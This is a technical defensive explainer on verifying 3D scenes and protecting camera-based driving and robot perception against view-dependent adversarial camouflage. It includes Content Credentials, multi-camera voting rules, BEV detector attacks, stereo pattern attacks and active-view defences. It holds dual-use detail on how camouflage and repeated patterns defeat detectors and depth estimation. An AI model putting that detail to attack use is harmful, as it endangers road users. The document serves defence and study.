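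A defender can check whether a file has changed since publication by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from every byte of the file, with the one the publisher released. Changing a single coefficient produces a different hash. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. The defender has to get the published hash from somewhere an attacker couldn't also change, such as the publisher's own site when the file comes from a sharing site.

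A matching hash doesn't prove that the original file was free of adversarial content. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, because converting a scene to another format or compressing it changes the bytes and therefore the hash. The defender should check the hash of the received file before converting or compressing it, then record a new hash for the resulting file.

A digital signature adds an identity to the hash. The main standard for signed origin records is *Content Credentials* (2026), from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Version 2.3 dates from January 2026, and imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure* lists 2.4 as the current version. A Content Credential contains one or more manifests, each with a signature and statements about the file, such as how it was made. A trusted time-stamp can also prove that the file existed by a certain date.

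Anyone with a key can sign a file, including someone who has just tampered with it, so the defender has to check both that the signature is valid and that the signer is the expected publisher. According to the C2PA standard, validation shows that the statements in the record belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with, but not whether they are good or bad. A valid signature on the CLOAK scene would prove who signed it, but the car would still look like road from above.

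Defenders also need to check whether their tools can read a credential in the file format they use. Docs.rs' *Asset handler architecture guide* documents a software library in which each format needs its own handler. If a format can't hold a manifest, C2PA's implementation guidance allows the manifest to be stored in a separate repository. Khronos Group's *KHR_xmp_json_ld* describes a ratified glTF extension for general metadata, including attribution, licence and creation date. Unless a signature covers these entries, anyone who edits the file can rewrite them.

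A missing credential is weak evidence, because many honest publishers don't use them and other software may drop them. Collomosse (2024) considers signed metadata, fingerprinting and watermarking each insufficient alone and recommends combining them. A watermark can help trace a file that has lost its metadata. But ownership watermarks are usually made to survive editing, so finding one suggests where the scene came from without showing that it is unchanged. *GuardMarkGS* (2026) is designed to trace ownership and deter later edits, which again concerns what happens after the owner releases a clean scene.

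### Photographs from an independent source

Signatures can cover the source photographs as well as the scene file. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) concerns records that distinguish pictures captured by sensors from those made or modified by AI. If a camera signs each photograph at capture and the defender accepts only that camera's signatures, someone who later replaces the overhead pictures can't give the replacements valid signatures. The signatures don't prove that the set is complete, so the defender should also check that the photographs cover every direction the system uses.

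The defender can get the most independent evidence by visiting the place and photographing it. If the system uses an overhead drone, a few dozen overhead photographs of the important objects may be enough, without a full reconstruction. The defender works out each camera position by matching the surroundings, but not the suspect object, to the scene file, then renders the file from those positions and compares the renders with the photographs. Building a second reconstruction from the photographs takes more work, but it allows comparison from directions between those photographed.

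The table shows which kinds of tampering each source of evidence can reveal. The entries for photographs hold if some of the photographs were taken from inside the target region.

| What happened | Publisher's hash or signature | Supplier's photographs | Defender's own photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after publication | Reveals it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| The publisher altered the file before signing it | No | Can reveal it if the photographs are genuine | Can reveal it |
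| Someone altered the photographs before the fit | No | Only through signs of editing or missing camera signatures | Can reveal it |
| The real object looks different from different angles | No | Only by comparing the photographs with one another | Only by comparing the photographs with one another |

The defender's own photographs can also expose a false object that looks the same from every side. They are less useful for things that move, since a car in the file may have driven away before the defender's visit. The defender can still check the road, the buildings and the signs. A stop sign that appears only in the file is a reason to reject the file until the supplier can show when the sign was there.

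## Systems with several cameras or a moving camera

A running system's own cameras can detect some of what an inspection missed, if at least one of them sees the object from outside the target region. Extra cameras help only if they view the object from sufficiently different directions, and the cameras on a single vehicle usually don't.

### How different the cameras' views are

The vehicles that recorded nuScenes, a public driving dataset, carry six outward-facing cameras. According to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), the front and side cameras each cover 70° and point 55° apart, so neighbouring ones share 15° of the horizon. The rear camera covers 110°. The six fields of view total 460°, so for distant objects, 100° of the full circle (28%) is visible to two cameras and the rest to only one. *VGD* (2025), a method that rebuilds driving scenes from these cameras with Gaussian splatting, gives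 the overlap as only about 10%. By either figure, a car around the vehicle usually appears in one camera at a time.

Other camera layouts overlap more. *Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) describes four fisheye cameras that each cover about 190°, which is enough to capture every direction in at least two images. On the vehicle in *WayveScenes101* (2024), two cameras about 0.9 and 1.2 metres from the front camera cover its entire field of view.

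View-dependent camouflage can still work against two cameras with overlapping views, because both may record the object from almost the same direction. Both can be inside a cone of half-angle δ if the angle between them, measured at the object, is at most 2δ. The table applies this to an object 20 metres away. The first row uses stereo cameras 0.3 metres apart, a distance that *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in driving systems.

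| Pair of cameras | Angle between them | Narrowest target region that can contain both (half-angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo pair, 0.3 m apart | 0.9° | 0.4° |
| Two cameras on one vehicle, 1.2 m apart | 3.4° | 1.7° |
| Cameras on two vehicles side by side, 3.5 m apart | 9.9° | 5° |
| Ground camera and a drone directly above the object | 89° | 44° |

Even the 5° region in the StealthAttack example could contain either of the first two pairs. Only the drone and the ground camera are far enough apart that a 30° region can't contain both, although an attacker could still build a separate region for each. The viewing directions of cameras on one vehicle differ more at close range. If two cameras are 1.2 metres apart, their directions to an object 2 metres away differ by 31°, so overlapping cameras protect a parking system more than a system watching the road ahead.

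### Combining what the cameras detect

Suppose three cameras view the same car. Each detects it with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. Camouflage lowers that probability to 0.1 for any camera inside the target region. The system can count the car as detected if any camera detects it, or only if at least two do.

| Cameras inside the target region | "Any camera" detects the car | "At least two" detects the car |
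|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.972 |
| One | 0.991 | 0.828 |
| Two | 0.919 | 0.172 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.028 |

With one camera affected, the "any camera" rule fails only if all three miss the car, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. The "at least two" rule fails 17.2% of the time, because the affected camera usually misses the car and both of the others must then detect it.

As with two cameras, the comparison reverses for a false object. The "any camera" rule accepts it, while the "at least two" rule rejects it unless another camera makes an unrelated mistake in the same place. The "any camera" rule also accepts more ordinary errors. If each of three cameras independently reports a non-existent object 1% of the time, the "any camera" rule accepts one about 3% of the time and the "at least two" rule about 0.03%.

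The better rule therefore depends on which harm is worse. If hitting a car is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the vehicle should brake whenever the chance that the car is real is above about 1%, so one camera's detection will often be enough. A system that adds traffic signs to a map can wait for a second view. A vehicle can also respond in stages, slowing down when one camera detects an obstacle and braking hard when a second one confirms it.

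Shared errors weaken both rules. Suppose each camera detects 90% of cars overall, but 5% of the time something defeats all three cameras at once, such as heavy rain or a weakness in their shared detector. The "any camera" rule then misses 5% of cars instead of 0.1%, even without camouflage, and a fourth camera would barely help. A pattern that fools the shared detector from every side can also get a false object past the "at least two" rule.

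On a vehicle with the nuScenes camera layout, a rule that at least two cameras must detect an object would reject most real objects, because most appear in only one camera's image. The system should count only the cameras with a clear view of the location being checked. If only one camera has a clear view, the system has to rely on another kind of sensor or on images taken at other times.

Tarchoun and colleagues argue that to defeat a detector that combines views, a patch must work in every view. This is true when the attacker wants to hide an object from a system that accepts a detection from any one camera. To make the same system detect a false object, the attacker needs to fool it in only one view.

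### Attacks on multi-camera 3D detection

Many driving systems use bird's-eye-view (BEV) models, which extract features from every camera's picture, place them on a grid representing the ground around the vehicle, and detect objects from the grid. These models merge the cameras' features before detecting anything, so there are no separate answers from each camera to compare or vote on.

Early evidence suggested that this merging helps. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) describes a study in which a patch designed for a single-view detector did poorly against a multi-view one, and did worse the fewer views it affected. This is encouraging for a defender whose cameras are mostly outside the target region.

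The advantage of several cameras can disappear if the attack appears in every picture. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) tested patches on objects that two cameras could see. BEVDet, a bird's-eye-view (BEV) model, did slightly better than FCOS3D, which isn't a BEV model, on clean objects but much worse under attack. The test used the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in properties such as position and size. BEVDet's score fell from 33.8 to 11.1 with a small patch and to 6.2 with a patch twice as large, while FCOS3D's fell from 32.5 to 22.2 and 17.5.

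*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presented BEVCA, a camouflage that covers a whole car and is designed to make the car's trace in the BEV grid resemble that of an empty place. In a driving simulator with six cameras, the BEVFormer-base model's average precision for the car fell from 0.618 to 0.191. Average precision here counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the car's true position on the ground.

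Older camouflage designed for single-view detectors lowered the score only to between 0.559 and 0.593, and a patch lowered it to 0.601. The comparison favours BEVCA because Lyu and colleagues did not adapt the older patterns to the new models. It still shows that a strong attack on one kind of detector may have little effect on another.

They then stuck the printed camouflage on a full-size Audi and recorded it with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. Counting only the cars that each model detected with normal paint, ASR was 49.6% for BEVFormer-base, which they had used to design the pattern, and averaged 51.2% for three models they hadn't used. Each paint scheme had 150 samples, all showing the same car, so the results are weak evidence about other vehicles.

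BEVCA's effect varied with the car's position. In the simulator, Lyu and colleagues placed the car at four distances in each of six directions from the test vehicle, with 40 samples per position. Average precision ranged from 0.001 to 0.641. The highest value, for a car 15 metres directly behind the test vehicle, was slightly above the overall score for the clean car. Even camouflage designed to work from all sides can therefore fail in some positions, which gives a system that moves or has another viewpoint a chance to detect the car.

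None of these attacks used view-dependent content, so the figures don't show how a BEV model would handle a car that looks like road from one camera and like a car from another. With the nuScenes layout, hiding the car from the only camera facing it could leave the grid almost empty where the car is. Features from earlier images might help if the model uses them and the car was outside the target region when they were taken.

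### Vehicles and robots that share observations

Vehicles and robots can get much more varied views by sharing observations. Two cars approaching a crossroads on different streets may see the same parked vehicle from directions 90° apart. But each one then has to rely on data from the others. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, notes that a malicious or faulty participant can send false data, such as false features, false object lists and false positions.

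In ROBOSAC, one defence in the survey, a robot combines data from random subsets of the other participants and compares each result with what it perceives on its own. If the two agree well enough, the robot treats the subset as free of attackers. Suppose five other participants share data and one is an attacker. A random pair excludes the attacker 60% of the time, so six independent draws have a 99.6% chance of including at least one pair without the attacker.

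View-dependent camouflage could mislead this kind of defence without anyone sending false data. If a robot inside the target region sees only road while its neighbours correctly report a car, it may reject them as attackers. It would seem to have reason to trust a neighbour that is also inside the region, because both make the same mistake. The robot should therefore consider where each observation came from. When honest-looking reports from separate directions conflict about an object, it should treat the object as disputed and drive cautiously around it before deciding which neighbours to exclude.

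This is an inference, since the research focuses on dishonest participants. *GLST* (2026) defends against several attackers who inject false features, and *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) addresses networks in which no vehicle is trusted. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) covers attacks on the trust between vehicles. A defense that works against tampered messages won't necessarily work against an object whose appearance differs between honest cameras.

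### What stereo cameras add

Stereo cameras are too close together to give a useful second opinion on what an object looks like, but they can measure its shape. A point appears slightly further to one side in one picture than in the other. This shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

Z = fB / d

Here Z is the distance to the point, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the disparity in pixels.

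A car whose roof looks like road is still about 1.5 metres high. For a drone flying 10 metres above the road with f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, the road has a disparity of 30 pixels and the roof 35.3, so the drone could detect a car-sized raised area that its detector classifies as road. At 30 metres, the disparities are 10 and 10.5 pixels, and measurement errors can easily hide the half-pixel difference. Researchers haven't tested this check against view-dependent camouflage, and it relies on the attack leaving the car's shape unchanged.

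Repeated patterns can also cause errors in stereo depth. To measure the disparity, software has to find the same point in both pictures, and a repeated pattern has several matches that look equally good. With the same cameras, a striped surface 15 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 15 and 25 pixels also fit, so the software may calculate a distance of 20 or 12 metres instead.

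*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September news release from the University of Florida, describes tests of this problem. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found it in multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can cause this error if it is in the right place, and so can ordinary objects such as striped fences, without an attacker.

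The release doesn't give the size or frequency of the errors. The team is due to present the full study in November. It has also developed two defences. One changes conventional software so that it recognises repeated patterns and doesn't choose a wrong match. The other modifies AI models so that they respond differently to such patterns.

*DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a texture misled stereo systems in digital tests but worked poorly on physical patches. Patches with regular gaps between the repeats were much more effective and also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole object with a texture that blended its measured depth into the background. Such textures led a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty routes.

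Both cameras record the same texture, so these patterns aren't view-dependent camouflage, but an attacker could combine them with a false appearance to defeat the shape check as well. Laser scanners and radar measure distance without matching visual patterns, so they offer more independent evidence than a second camera beside the first. The nuScenes vehicles carry one laser scanner and five radars. However, the MAEAD survey notes that attackers can also feed false signals to laser scanners.

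### Checks over time

A single moving camera can see an object from several directions, one after another. *GroundControl* (2026) points out that the views of the cameras on the nuScenes vehicles overlap very little at any one moment, and that the vehicle's motion provides further overlap. If the identity the system assigns to an object changes as the camera leaves the target region, that is evidence that something is wrong, but it is useful only if the change comes early enough.

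Take a real stop sign that shows a clock face to approaching traffic. The target region is centred on the direction of the road, and the vehicle's camera passes 3 metres to the side of the sign. Ignoring height, the camera leaves a region of half-angle δ at a distance of

3 m / tan δ

from the sign, measured along the road. The table assumes a speed of 50 km/h and a detector that can recognise the sign from 60 metres.

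| Half-angle of the target region | Time inside it after the 60 m mark | Distance left on leaving | Time left at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.9 s | 34 m | 2.5 s |
| 10° | 3.1 s | 17 m | 1.2 s |
| 30° | 3.9 s | 5 m | 0.4 s |

If the system takes half a second to detect the change and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. It can stop in time for the 5° region but not for the other two. At 30 km/h it needs about 9 metres, so the 10° region also leaves enough room. At 80 km/h it needs about 46 metres, and none of the three regions leaves enough room.

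Observing for longer helps least when the object is directly ahead. A vehicle driving straight towards a hidden car keeps seeing it from the same direction, so it never leaves the target region. If the camera's path is half a metre to one side, it stays inside a region extending 10° to either side until it is 2.8 metres from the car. Changing lanes would help, but the vehicle would first have to detect a possible obstacle.

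A drone that flies over a parked car passes through the region faster. If it is 30 metres above the car and moves at 10 metres per second, it crosses the middle of a 30° region in 3.5 seconds and that of a 5° region in half a second. If its tracking software deletes any object that goes undetected for a second, it would keep its record of the car through the narrow region but delete it in the wide one. The software should therefore keep a record of a parked car until there is a reason to delete it, such as footage of the car driving away. If the detector stops finding the car while its parking place is in full view, the system can mark that place as uncertain.

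Tracking also works when the drone starts inside the target region. The drone first records an apparently empty stretch of road, and then a car appears there without having driven in. This is a good reason to fly back and look again, though it doesn't prove tampering.

PercepGuard (2023) checks whether an object's label fits the way its bounding box moves and changes size over several pictures, so it can raise an alarm if something labelled a person moves like a car. A similar check could expose the stop sign on the back of the CLOAK car once the car drove off, because stop signs don't travel along the road. This kind of check doesn't work if the camouflage hides the object, because there is no box to track. More recent work applies checks over space and time to shared perception, and the MAEAD survey lists one such method for finding malicious participants.

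### Cameras that choose their next view

A robot or drone doesn't have to wait for its route to reveal another side of an object, because it can move to get a better view. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense* (EAD), trained a system to do this against adversarial patches. It works in a loop:

1. A perception network combines the current picture with a stored summary of the earlier ones.
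2. It updates the summary and gives an answer, such as the identity of a face.
3. A second network uses the summary to choose how the camera should move.
4. The camera takes another picture from the new position, and the loop repeats.

Wu and colleagues show that, in theory, the training favours the movement that reduces uncertainty the most in a single step:

gain = H(y | b) − H(y | b, o)

Here y is the correct answer, b is the summary of earlier pictures, o is the new picture, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system assigns two answers a probability of 50% each, H is 1 bit. If the next picture raises one of them to 90%, H falls to 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits.

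Choosing the best single step can be short-sighted. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found that EAD often went back to viewpoints it had already tried. Their version, Rein-EAD, learns by trial and error to choose a good sequence of views. The reward for each step is

reward = previous error − γ × new error

where γ is a discount factor. With γ close to 1, a movement that lowers the error from 0.8 to 0.3 earns about 0.5. Rein-EAD can also learn in simulators that don't let the program calculate how a camera movement changes the picture, which EAD needs. In the face tests it took up to 16 steps, compared with EAD's four.

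Yang and colleagues tested both systems on face recognition with computer-generated 3D heads, and Rein-EAD on scanned everyday objects. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker adapted the patch to the defence. For faces, it shows the worst result among several such attacks.

| Task | No defence | EAD | Rein-EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making one person pass for another | 100% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
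| Hiding a person's identity | 100% | 22.1% | 14.4% |
| Making the system misname an object | 100% | not tested | 29.0% |

Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same or rose slightly. The 29% failure rate for objects is still substantial, although the best other defence in that test let through 45%.

The researchers also tested vehicle detection in CARLA, a driving simulator, with patches that covered a quarter of each vehicle's bounding box in the front view. They measured average precision over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%. Without a defence, the patches lowered average precision from 80.97 to between 28.47 and 38.87, depending on the attack. With Rein-EAD, it was 83.15 for vehicles without patches and at least 81.97 under each of the four attacks.

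Moving the camera alone isn't enough. In the face tests, a system that moved at random and combined the resulting views failed against 76.8% of patches designed to withstand changes of up to 15° in viewing angle, while Rein-EAD failed against 7.4%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how Rein-EAD chooses and combines views.

None of these tests involved view-dependent camouflage, so any benefit against it is an inference, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results. In the face tests, Yang and colleagues limited the camera's movement so that the system couldn't turn until the patch was out of sight. A defender would have no reason to set that limit against view-dependent camouflage, because the camera should move out of the target region.

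A system that moves to reduce its uncertainty may not move when it is confidently wrong. A patch often looks strange, but a car disguised as road may look like ordinary empty road. The defender could train the system on scenes with view-dependent content, or require it to take a few views from widely separated directions however certain it is.

The system also needs room to move. The object tests allowed the camera to move through 180° horizontally and 90° vertically. A drone or robot arm may have that much freedom, but a car in traffic doesn't. Attackers may also plan for a robot's movement. The survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes research on attacks against navigating robots and similar agents as still relatively limited, but it includes an attack that optimises patches over several viewpoints.

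### Tampered scenes in simulation and training

A tampered scene can cause harm even if the running system never loads it, because developers may already have used it to test or train the detector.

In testing, camouflage can distort a detector's measured performance by an amount small enough to seem normal. Suppose a team uses 1,000 rendered pictures of cars, and the detector normally finds 95% of them. If 30 of the pictures are taken from inside a target region and the detector finds only 10% of those cars, the overall rate falls to 92.5%. The team may blame difficult scenes and spend time correcting a weakness that doesn't exist on real roads. If the team uses the same pictures to compare two detectors, it may choose the one that happens to handle this camouflage better.

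The camouflage's effect on training depends on where the labels come from. A simulator often labels objects from their known positions, so a picture in which the car looks like road is still labeled "car". Training on many such pictures could teach the detector to report cars on empty road. If another detector labels the pictures instead, it may miss the car, and training then treats the car as background. The new detector could learn to ignore similar-looking cars even though nobody has attacked it directly.

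Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that a small amount of simulated data can have a large effect. One pass through 500 simulated samples raised BEVFormer-base's average precision for the clean car in the simulator from 0.309 to 0.618. In a separate experiment, training on 500 samples of the camouflaged car raised the score under attack from 0.191 to 0.615. A smaller model, BEVFormer-tiny, improved only from 0.381 to 0.416. The training samples had not been tampered with, and the tests used the same simulator and camouflage, so the results don't show how much tampered scenes would damage a detector on real roads.

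The layout of vehicle cameras may make tampered scenes easier to produce. StealthAttack worked best where few other cameras covered the attacked part of the scene. The views of outward-facing cameras overlap little at any moment, so an object that the vehicle passes only once may appear in few photographs. Photographs from other journeys, taken in other lanes or directions, would give the reconstruction more evidence against an altered photograph.

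WayveScenes101 tests reconstructions against pictures from its front camera, none of which are used in the fitting. This is a stricter test than holding back pictures from cameras that also supplied training pictures. But the front camera is only about a metre from its neighbours, so its viewing angle on an object 20 metres away differs from theirs by about 3°. A scene can pass this test and still contain a false appearance that shows only from above or from the side.

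A team should therefore check each scene from multiple angles before adding it to its training or test data, and record which scene each rendered picture came from. If a later check finds a problem with a scene, the team can remove that scene's pictures and retrain the detector. The team should also test the finished detector on real photographs that were not used to build the scenes, and report the results separately for each viewing direction.
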